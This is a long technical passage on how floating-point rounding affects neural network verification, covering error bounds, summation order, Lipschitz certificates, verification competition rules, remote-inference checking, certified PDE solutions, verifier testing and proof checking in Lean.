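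Dividing by κ converts an error in the activation's output into an equivalent change in its input. When the function is nearly flat, even a tiny output error corresponds to a large input change. One example is the S-shaped function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2 for tanh in their software. At an input of 5, κ is about 0.0009, so evaluating tanh counts as roughly 2,200 extra roundings, more than the 1,024 in the sum above. They recommend higher precision for activations where the function is nearly flat. The large backward error matters less than its size suggests, however, because the equivalent input change barely affects the output of such a function. ReLU adds nothing to the bound, since computers evaluate it exactly.

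Stronger assumptions give smaller bounds:

| Assumption | Approximate bound on the relative change in each weight |
|---|---|
| Standard model only | (*n* + ℓ/κ)*u* |
| Errors in the sums average out to zero | (λ√*n* + ℓ/κ)*u* |
| Errors in the activations do too | λ√(*n* + ℓ²/κ²) *u* |
| Errors in the sums average out, and so do the weights | (*c* + ℓ/κ)*u*, with *c* about 2.5 |

The last bound does not grow with the width of the layer, which helps explain why very large networks work in low precision. Trained weights often do average close to zero. The assumption about rounding errors in the sums holds if the hardware uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. With ordinary rounding, the assumption is only plausible.

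The constant λ sets how often a probabilistic bound may fail. For the second and third rows, the probability of failure is at most 2 exp(−λ²/2) times the number of weights. Beuzeville and colleagues used λ = 1 in their experiments. This limit then exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Their fully connected test network has 897,000 weights, so a 99% guarantee would require λ of about 6.2. Their plotted curves are therefore estimates, though they work well.

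The first experiments used one-layer tanh networks with random weights, run in 32-bit arithmetic and compared with 64-bit results. When all the weights were positive, the √*n* bound followed the measured backward error almost exactly. When the weights averaged zero, it overestimated the error, and the width-independent bound fitted better. The same was true of two networks trained to recognise clothing in small pictures, both about 90% accurate. The convolutional network's backward error was about a tenth of the fully connected network's, but their forward errors were similar, so the convolutional network's condition number was about ten times as large.

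Given the theorem, a proof could include rounding by verifying the property for every network whose weights differ from the original weights by no more than the bound. Tumlin and colleagues, using the star sets described earlier, already let weights vary by 0.2%, over thirty times the 32-bit bound for 1,024 terms. But they varied the weights in only one layer, and rounding affects every layer.

### The order of the additions

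In floating-point arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), though the two are always equal for real numbers. Adding the 1,024 ones one at a time in bfloat16 gives 256. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting totals in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 1,024, because every intermediate total is a power of two. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a 64-bit example in which, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1.

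The order in which a program adds the terms of a network's sums depends on the processor, the software library and even the batch size (the number of inputs the program handles at once), not on the network's weights. Parallel processors divide a sum among many threads, and the order in which they combine the partial results can change from one run to the next.

Because of this, interval arithmetic can bound the exact value of a formula without bounding what the deployed program computes. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in double precision with outward rounding. Every step is exact, so it returns the range [1, 1], which contains the true value. If the deployed program instead computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the first sum rounds to 2⁵³ and the answer is 0, which is outside the range.

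Szász and colleagues prove that in any IEEE 754 environment that allows every order of addition, whatever its rounding mode, an interval calculation in one order will, for some inputs, miss a result that another order produces. Zonotopes and linear relaxation have the same problem, because on a plain sum of constants both reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it. Interval arithmetic is safe if it adds the numbers in the same order as the network that runs, with the same precision and rounding. If that order is unknown, the verifier needs to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that order is NP-hard.

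A verifier can cover every order with less computation by accepting looser bounds. As Murray points out, the classical bound for a sum of products holds whatever the order of addition. For the three numbers above, two additions give an error of at most about 2*u* × (2⁵³ + 1 + 2⁵³), or 4, so the computed total must lie between about −3 and 5, which includes both 0 and 1. A verifier could add such an allowance to each sum without knowing the order, though it would still need to know the number format.

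Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on digit classifiers they had altered to behave differently in different environments. One was 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. In one GPU setup, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 switched its behavior. A verifier failed a test if it declared any of 100 images robust.

| What differed between environments | Configurations that failed |
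|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration therefore failed at least two tests. The four that passed the harder order test seem to have passed by luck, since nothing in their methods guarantees it. However, the network in the hardest test never misbehaved in the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, so those failures concern an order that is possible but nobody observed.

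These results matter most when someone verifies a network from a source they don't trust. An honestly trained network's outputs normally change only slightly between environments, and this alters a label only when two classes are almost tied.

### Making a proof cover the running network

The simplest remedy is to prove a tighter bound than the specification requires. In the two-ReLU example, *y* never exceeds 2 and the specification allows 2.5, leaving a slack of 0.5. Each path through the network involves two rounded additions, so the computed output is at most 2(1 + *u*)². That exceeds 2 by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.016 in bfloat16. Both are far below 0.5, so the computed output meets the specification in either format. If the specification were *y* ≤ 2, there would be no slack, and the proof would need a separate argument about rounding.

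A verifier does not normally report the slack, because it stops as soon as its bound meets the specification. The user can instead tighten the specification first. For example, proving that the formula stays below 2.48 is enough to show that the bfloat16 program stays below 2.5. The verifier must also guard against rounding error in its own calculation, by rounding outward or using exact fractions.

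Murray's work on Lipschitz certificates uses the same idea. An ordinary certificate requires the gap *g* between the top two scores to exceed *L*ε, the gap's Lipschitz constant times the radius. The floating-point program has no Lipschitz constant of its own, because its rounded output moves in jumps, and a jump does not shrink as two inputs get closer together. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact formula and subtracts two rounding bounds:

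*g* − *L*ε − *E*₁ − *E*₂ > 0.

*E*₁ bounds the difference between the program and the formula at the original input, and *E*₂ bounds the largest such difference anywhere within the radius. With a gap of 2, a constant of 8 and a radius of 0.2, the ordinary certificate has a margin of 2 − 8 × 0.2 = 0.4, so *E*₁ + *E*₂ must be less than 0.4. The method calculates both by passing an error bound from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the norm of its weight matrix and adds new rounding error. A separate check rules out overflow.

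Lipschitz certificates are already cautious, but rounding error can still make them false. Murray looked for false certificates from a formally verified program that computes them in exact arithmetic. The ones he found for ordinary trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter, and he found none when he searched ordinary test images at the standard radii. He also tested networks with maliciously altered weights. An altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before. The program certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For altered classifiers of clothing and of small photographs, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false.

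The following table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, for six unaltered networks in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the rounding bounds.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
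| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS particle physics | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

Accounting for rounding error only slightly lowers the share of images certified, except on CIFAR-10. The loss is larger there because rounding error grows with the size of the input, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class character images. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the character network has the same architecture and loses less than one point. The method certified as many images in 64-bit arithmetic as when it ignored rounding, but none in IEEE 16-bit arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is separate and unverified.

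Another remedy is to keep the order of addition, the number format and the rounding mode constant, so that a verifier can imitate them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. But Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *TAO* that forcing different machines to agree to the last bit means giving up the chip makers' well-tuned libraries and redesigning many parallel sums by hand.

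Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order because integer addition is exact unless the total overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so 1,024 of them add up to at most about 16.8 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit integer. The program still rounds when it scales the total back to 8 bits, but it does so at a known place and by no more than a known amount. Szász and colleagues mention the closely related fixed-point arithmetic as a route to verification that holds in practice. The verifier must then examine the integer network, because converting the weights changes the function.

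Finally, a verifier can model the floating-point operations themselves. Murray lists several that do, but they either fail to prove many properties or handle only small networks. FMIPVerify was tested on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Other researchers translate the network into C and use general program verifiers, which solved few problems in a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. A GPU version of DeepPoly certified 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images when Murray ignored rounding and 3.00% when he included most of it, because its rounding allowances compound through every product in the analysis. Murray counts DeepPoly and the zonotope tool DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, yet both failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Murray and Szász's team differ over what a tool may assume, since in those tests the deployed network could use a precision or an order of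 operations that the verifier had not.

Few leading tools attempt any of this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several others assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT's developers describe it as floating-point sound on an ordinary processor. Murray says it guards its own calculations against rounding error, which is a narrower guarantee than covering the deployed network.

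### The competition's tolerance rule

The organisers of the verification competition have to decide what counts as a counterexample when two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. In earlier years they accepted inputs and outputs that came within a small tolerance of meeting the conditions for a counterexample. This effectively loosened the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the loosened one.

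Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026, which requires a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools' proofs. For the property *y* ≤ 2.5, an output of 2.49995 would fall within this tolerance.

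Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers to the same question and both receive full marks. The rule also uses one floating-point program to score proofs that mostly concern real numbers, so a mathematically correct proof could in principle lose points because of a rounding error in the reference run. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that a fixed choice of software makes the verdicts reproducible but cannot define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation.

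### Language models and remote computation

Rounding differences are easier to see in language models. Yao and colleagues note that the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and even in repeated runs on one GPU. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. If two candidates have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. This can happen even when the program always picks the highest-scoring token.

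Mixing number formats can cause faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one that affected its Claude models on Google's TPU chips. The models calculated the probabilities of the next token in bfloat16, but the compiler carried out some of the operations in 32-bit arithmetic to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the program could then drop that token. When engineers corrected the mismatch in August 2025, they also removed an earlier workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. They replaced that method with an exact one and moved more operations to 32-bit arithmetic.

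Such differences also make it hard to check work done on someone else's computer. A customer who pays a company to run a particular model might receive the output of a smaller or less precise one. Repeating the calculation elsewhere would give a slightly different answer even if the company were honest. Yao and colleagues' system, TAO, uses bounds on rounding error to decide how large a difference to accept.

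The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the input and the output. Anyone may repeat the calculation and object within a set time. If someone objects, the provider divides the network into parts, and the challenger identifies the first part whose output differs too much. They keep dividing the disputed part in this way until one operation remains, such as a matrix multiplication, whose inputs both sides accept. The rounding error of one operation is much easier to bound than that of a whole network. If the provider's result lies outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee can repeat the operation and apply a tighter limit based on measurements.

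Yao and colleagues obtained the tighter limits by running each model on 50 inputs and several kinds of GPU, taking the largest differences and multiplying them by 3. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. They also tested whether a dishonest provider could change a model's answer while staying within the limits:

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
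|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6 to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4 to 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6 to 2.4% |
| Measured limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of attempts that succeeded, and the ranges reflect how close the target answer was to winning originally. A valid worst-case bound can therefore still leave a cheating provider enough room to change the answer. The measured limits also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest runs of each model, but they are based on a sample and a safety factor, so a better attack might still get past them. TAO needs access to the model's weights and structure, which suits openly published models. It checks only that the provider ran the agreed network, so a network with a dangerous flaw would pass if the provider ran it faithfully.

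## Checking a finished answer instead of trusting how it was found

TAO checks that a provider carried out the agreed calculation. For some problems, the user can check the answer directly instead. For example, if a program gives 1.4142 as the square root of 2, the user can square it and compare the result with 2 without knowing how the program found it. Numerical analysts call this a posteriori verification. The answer can come from an unreliable method, or even a random guess, as long as the test applied to it is rigorous.

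### The interval Newton test

Squaring 1.4142 shows that it nearly solves *x*² = 2. It doesn't prove that an exact solution lies nearby, which for more complicated equations is a real question. The interval Newton test can prove this. Write *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 2, take the interval *X* = [1.4, 1.5] with midpoint *m* = 1.45, and compute

*N*(*X*) = *m* − *f*(*m*)/*f*′(*X*).

Here *f*(*m*) = 0.1025, and the derivative 2*x* ranges over [2.8, 3.0]. With outward rounding, *N*(*X*) is [1.41339, 1.41584]. This lies inside [1.4, 1.5], which proves that [1.4, 1.5] contains exactly one root.

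The proof uses the function *g*(*x*) = 1.45 − 0.1025/(*x* + 1.45). For any *x* in *X*, the divisor *x* + 1.45 lies between 2.8 and 3.0, so *g*(*x*) lies in *N*(*X*) and therefore in *X*. A continuous function that maps a closed interval into itself has at least one point where *g*(*x*) = *x*, and rearranging this equation gives *x*² = 2. *X* contains only one root because the derivative of *x*² − 2 is never zero there.

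The test can also rule roots out. Any root in *X* must also lie in *N*(*X*). For *X* = [1.5, 1.6], *N*(*X*) is [1.41583, 1.42422], which doesn't overlap *X*, so *X* contains no root. Applying the test again to [1.41339, 1.41584] narrows the root's location to an interval less than a millionth wide.

For a single equation, a change of sign would have been a simpler proof that a root exists, but the Newton test also works for systems of many equations, with boxes in place of intervals. Similar tests have settled major questions. In 1999 Warwick Tucker proved that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, have a strange attractor, as simulations had suggested since the 1960s. His program used interval arithmetic to follow small boxes of starting points out of a region and confirm that they returned inside it. He treated paths that pass close to the origin separately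 because they can take arbitrarily long to return.

*Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018) describes the general plan, in which mathematicians reduce a theorem to a set of conditions and a computer then checks them rigorously. The conditions have to be inequalities, since interval arithmetic can prove that one number is smaller than another but can rarely prove that two are equal.

### Residuals and stability

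For a differential equation, the test starts from the residual, which is what remains after substituting the proposed solution into the equation. For example, the equation *u*′ = −*u* with *u*(0) = 1 has the exact solution e⁻ᵗ. If a program proposes *v*(*t*) = 1 − *t* + *t*²/2, the residual *v*′ + *v* is *t*²/2, whereas an exact solution would make it zero.

The error *e* = *v* − *u* starts at zero and satisfies *e*′ = −*e* + *t*²/2. The term −*e* only pulls the error back toward zero, so the error at time *t* is at most the residual accumulated so far, *t*³/6, which can be computed without knowing the exact solution. At *t* = 1 this bound is 0.167, and the actual error is 0.132.

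The residual corresponds to the backward error, because *v* exactly solves the slightly different equation *v*′ = −*v* + *t*²/2. A stability constant, the counterpart of the condition number, bounds how much the equation can magnify the residual. For *u*′ = 10*u*, a constant residual of 0.001 grows into an error of about 2.2 by *t* = 1. A small residual is therefore good evidence of a small error only if the stability constant is not too large.

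A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is trained to make the residual small. It takes a point in space and time and returns a proposed value for the solution. The training loss adds up the squared residuals at many sample points, so the network needs no measurements or simulation results. A low loss can be misleading because the residual may be large between the sample points, or because the loss may not reflect the error well.

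Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, gives an example of the second problem. The loss for a heat-type equation can use either the implicit or the explicit Euler method, two standard ways of stepping through time. Both losses approximate the equation equally well, but he can prove convergence only for networks trained on the implicit one. In experiments, the explicit loss became less stable as the number of spatial training points grew, much as the classical explicit method does on fine grids.

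### Error bounds for trained networks

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, calculate guaranteed error bounds for networks that solve differential equations. Their main example is the heat equation. If *g* is the temperature at the start and κ is the rate at which heat spreads, they prove that a proposed solution *v* satisfies

largest error at any time ≤ (√*d* / (π√κ)) ‖residual‖ + ‖*v*(·, 0) − *g*‖.

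Here *d* is the number of space dimensions plus one for time, and the double bars mean the square root of the integral of the square. The formula requires *v* to be zero at the edges of the region, so Haugen and colleagues multiply the network's output by a factor that is zero there.

The integral is the difficult part, because a program can evaluate the residual at only finitely many points. Their algorithm divides space and time into small cells, evaluates the residual at the centre of each, and bounds how much it can change within the cell. The residual of the heat equation contains second derivatives of the network, so bounding its change requires bounds on third derivatives. The algorithm computes these layer by layer, using how far each unit's input can move within the cell to bound how much the slope of the activation function can change. ReLU is unsuitable because its second derivative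 is zero everywhere except at the kink, so they use max(0, *z*)ⁿ with *n* at least 3. Their bounds on second and third derivatives apply to networks with two hidden layers.

If the total error bound is below the user's tolerance, the algorithm accepts the network. Otherwise it halves the cells and tries again. It never accepts an inaccurate network, but it has no step for rejecting one either, although Haugen and colleagues describe their algorithms as detecting and rejecting inaccurate networks. Instead, it may go on refining the cells forever. This can also happen with an accurate network, because a function can be close to the solution while its derivatives are far from the solution's, which can make the residual large. A second algorithm therefore works through a sequence of networks, such as successive stages of training. It is certain to stop if some of these networks approach the solution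 in both their values and the derivatives that appear in the equation.

Haugen and colleagues argue that a priori bounds cannot replace such checks. Existing theorems show that accurate networks exist, or describe the network with the lowest possible loss, but training may return a different one. A bound that covered the trained network would require analysing the whole optimisation. In the worst case this is impossible, for the same reason that no algorithm can find some of the stable networks in Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's theorem. A priori bounds may still be possible in special cases, but checking the finished network does not require analysing the optimisation.

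The experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on the heat equation in one space dimension with *g* = sin π*x* and κ = 1/π². According to the published figures, the residual adds at most 0.0053 to the error. Proving this took 3.2 billion cells and about 10 hours on one GPU. A calculation with 50 million cells, which a laptop can do, gives a bound of 0.0064. Even at this coarser spacing, each additional space dimension would multiply the number of cells by 10,000.

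However, the figures for the starting temperature add another 1.015, which brings the total bound to about 1.02. The starting temperature has size 1, so a network that returned zero everywhere would get a slightly better bound. The published figures therefore do not certify an accurate solution. The network is probably accurate all the same, because its squared norm before multiplication by the edge factor is 1.354, and the exact solution requires about 1.350. It is more likely that the starting-temperature figures were miscalculated or misprinted.

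### Proving that an exact solution exists

The heat equation is linear, and mathematicians already know that it has a solution. For a nonlinear equation, a function with a tiny residual may have no exact solution anywhere near it. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let δ bound the residual, let *K* bound the inverse of the linearised equation at the proposed solution, and let *L* bound how fast the linearisation changes. If

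2*K*²*L*δ ≤ 1,

then an exact solution lies within a distance 2*K*δ.

For *x*² = 2 and the proposed root 1.4142, δ is 3.84 × 10⁻⁵, *K* is 1/2.8284, or about 0.354, and *L* is 2. The left side of the condition is about 0.00002, so the condition holds and an exact root lies within 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of 1.4142. The true distance is about half that. For a differential equation, *K* is the stability constant, and finding a rigorous value for it is often the hardest part of the proof.

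Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026), in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, used PINNs to search for waves that travel without changing shape under gravity and surface tension. The networks learned each wave's shape and speed from the equation alone, and first reproduced three known families of tall waves. Shavit and colleagues then started from one of these families and let the surface tension vary, which led to waves that, to their knowledge, nobody had computed before.

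They stored one new wave as a fixed, finite set of numbers, so the certificate does not depend on the network that found the wave. They then used interval arithmetic to bound the residual along the whole surface. The bound is close to the limit of double precision, and it accounts for rounding, the gaps between grid points, and the errors from representing the wave with finitely many frequencies.

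This proves that the wave almost satisfies the equation. Proving that an exact wave lies nearby would take a further argument. Ordinary differential equations with a given starting value are easier, because general theorems often guarantee that a solution exists. According to Shavit and colleagues, Tanaka and Yatabe have combined PINNs with interval-based verification for nonlinear ordinary differential equations.

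### Answers without an equation

An image classifier's answer has no residual because the label "dog" isn't meant to satisfy an equation. A Lipschitz certificate also comes from a finished answer, but it measures how far the image is from getting a different label, and a wrong label can have a large certified radius. A chatbot's answer to a history question has no residual either. A reader can look up the facts, but no formula measures how wrong the answer is.

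A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, can certify a mathematical argument no matter how it was produced. Makridakis points out that even scientific computing has no such universal test, and concludes that its reliability has to come from the method. Residual bounds are a partial exception, but they need a separate stability theorem for each kind of equation.

Some outputs of AI systems are proofs and can be checked as strictly as any other proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Readers can rely on the Lean version without knowing anything about the model, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the intended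 one. A program written by a model can also come with a proof that it meets a specification. Testing the program is easier but covers only the cases tested.

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum build such a check into training in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their models learn to accompany each answer with a proof that convinces a fixed verification program. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the numbers 4 and −5 prove it, because

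4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verification program checks this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must divide the left side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18.

The verification program will often reject a badly trained model's answers, but it won't accept a wrong divisor. The user thus has a guarantee for each accepted answer, although in general the method allows the program a small chance of error. Writing the program requires a specification, which exists for arithmetic, formal proofs and many programming tasks, but not for recognising dogs.

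### When verifiers are wrong

A network verifier is a complicated program and can give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding. If it reports a violation, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check.

For the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Another established tool, nnenum, had 58, and an early prototype called Agate had 955. The AI-written Vibecheck does not appear on the list. Because the counts include reports of a violation that lacked a counterexample, NeuralSAT's 94 may not all be wrong answers. The list may also omit some wrong answers, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false claim of proof only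 if another tool finds a counterexample.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this problem by building networks whose robustness they can establish without a verifier. One construction begins with a layer that computes

*t* + ReLU(*a* − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − *b*)

for each input *x*. This equals *t* for every *x* between *a* and *b*, so the rest of the network receives the same values throughout the permitted range. However large and complicated it is, its output cannot change.

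Another construction uses the difference ReLU(*s* + *b*) − ReLU(*s* + *c*), with *b* greater than *c*. The difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately may be unable to prove this because of the dependency problem of interval arithmetic.

They gave five verifiers 225 robust cases, with up to ten minutes for each:

| Verifier | Cases proved robust |
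|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 |
| PyRAT | 160 |
| Marabou | 122 |
| nnenum | 105 |

Many of the other cases timed out or involved a type of network that the tool doesn't support. But several verifiers wrongly reported that robust networks were not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, some occurred when the permitted change was 99.9% of the largest safe change.

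False claims of robustness are more dangerous, and a test set of only robust cases can't reveal them. In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues used changes slightly larger than the safe limit. One popular verifier wrongly declared some of these cases robust because of a bug in how it handled "or" conditions on the outputs, which its developers have since fixed.

Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, the label is based on a numerical search that found no violation from 50 random starting points. The labels for cases near the safe limit depend on a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers normally have their own tolerances.

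### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Users can have a verifier produce a certificate with each answer instead of testing the verifier on known cases. The certificate is data that a simpler, trusted program can use to confirm the result. For a claim that no violation exists, the certificate records each case and why it is impossible.

Consider again *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose some input made *y* larger than 2.5. Call the outputs of the two ReLUs *h*₁ and *h*₂. If both ReLUs are active, then

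*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂,  *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂,  *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

Adding the three equations and cancelling gives *y* = 2*x*₁, which is impossible because *y* exceeds 2.5 and 2*x*₁ is at most 2. The certificate for this case needs only the multipliers that the checker uses to combine the equations, which are 1, 1 and 1. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them may take work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions.

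If the first ReLU is inactive, *h*₁ is 0. The checker then also needs the fact that *h*₂ is at most 2, which holds because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 2. This step uses the ReLU itself, so the certificate records it as a separate lemma. If only the first ReLU is active, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at most 2. The proof therefore consists of three cases, their multipliers and a lemma.

Proofs for realistic networks are much larger. In Marabou's format, each final case for one of the aircraft networks would need a list of about 600 multipliers. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits on its first property, so a proof with that many splits would contain about 22 million numbers, not counting lemmas. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proofs take up a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch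 off any optimisation the proof format doesn't support.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink the proofs that a verifier produces. Their verifier records every lemma it finds, including many that aren't used in the final contradictions. Their method works backwards from each contradiction, keeps only the lemmas used to derive it, and then tries to remove any that aren't needed. Across several benchmarks, the best version made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%. It added 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time.

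Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network instead of the original. They merge units with similar bounds and replace some of the added constants with intervals wide enough to cover the difference. One part of the certificate shows that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other shows that its outputs include all those of the original. They expected much smaller proofs but had not yet measured the reduction. Certificates are still optional in the competition, whose organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

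### Formalisation in Lean

A certificate is useful only if it applies to the network it was meant to verify. Developers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and a mistake in the conversion can change what the network computes. The verifier's proof may then be valid for the converted network but not for the original.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Lean definition of a network to run, train and verify it. Lean also rejects networks whose layers have incompatible shapes. Other tools can search for bounds by any method, because TorchLean recalculates the bounds before accepting the result.

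On 30 competition-style questions about digit classifiers, TorchLean's two checked versions of CROWN each proved 6, its checked interval method proved none, and an unchecked version of α-CROWN proved 13. The checked CROWN versions took 14 and 23 seconds in total, compared with about 8 for α-CROWN. Even the checked results depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's trusted core cannot inspect. In another test, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 small digit images at an average of 0.03 milliseconds each, but the classifier was a single linear layer, for which robustness is easy to prove.

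TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, so proofs can account for rounding. One stage in the training of a small controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python. Users can run networks faster on a GPU, but then they have to trust or test the GPU code, because Lean does not prove it correct.

Shavit and colleagues divide their water-wave proof similarly. A program of several hundred lines computes the interval bounds, and Lean checks the reasoning from those bounds to the theorem. Anyone who doubts the result therefore still has to trust or examine the interval program, but not the reasoning. A language model helped write both parts. Its mistakes could have wasted time, but Lean would have rejected a faulty deduction.

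Machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. Language models can now write much of a proof, which reduces the human effort needed.

It may therefore become practical to verify the checkers described above, or the software that runs a network. But the network's weights are data that this software processes, so a proof that the software never causes a memory error holds equally for an accurate classifier and for one that labels every picture "cat". Proving something about the classifier itself still requires a specification of its outputs and a search that accounts for its particular weights.

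## Testing code by its rate of convergence

Engineers usually test a simulation program rather than prove it correct. They run it on successively finer grids and check whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. For a second-order method, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing should divide the error by about four. A program with a mistake can still give plausible answers, but their error seldom shrinks at exactly the predicted rate.

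### Manufactured solutions

To measure the error, a tester needs a problem with a known answer. Such problems are rare for complicated equations, and *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) notes that the available ones often leave out much of the physics. For example, in the flow between a fixed plate and a moving one, the speed changes linearly across the gap. The viscosity term is a second derivative of the speed, so it is zero everywhere, and a program could get it wrong and still pass.

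In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks a function, substitutes it into the equation, and adds whatever is left over to the equation as a source term, so that the function solves the modified equation exactly. The function needn't be physically realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

A simple example is the equation −*u*″ = *f* between 0 and 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. Choosing the solution *u* = sin π*x* gives *f* = π² sin π*x* and an exact value of 1 at the midpoint. The standard second-order method replaces *u*″ with (*u*ᵢ₋₁ − 2*u*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ₊₁)/*h*², where *h* is the grid spacing. The table gives the error at the midpoint for a correct program and for one in which a typing mistake multiplies the second derivative by 1.01.

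| Grid spacing | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | 0.0426 |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 0.0029 |
| 1/16 | 0.0032 | −0.0067 |
| 1/32 | 0.0008 | −0.0091 |

The observed order of accuracy is

*p* = log(*E*₂/*E*₁) / log *r*,

where *E*₂ and *E*₁ are the errors on the coarser and finer grids and *r* is the ratio of their spacings. For the correct program this gives 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00. The faulty program is more accurate on the two coarsest grids, because its two errors partly cancel, so a test on a single coarse grid would favour it. On finer grids its error approaches −0.0099 instead of zero.

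Roy recommends smooth functions whose derivatives don't vanish, so that the test exercises every term of the equation and none dominates. Rounding error and iterative error should each be at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error, or they will distort the observed order. *Verification of Euler/Navier-Stokes codes using the method of manufactured solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004) reports that two programs for simulating air flow passed such a test, both showing second-order accuracy on grids ranging from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points.

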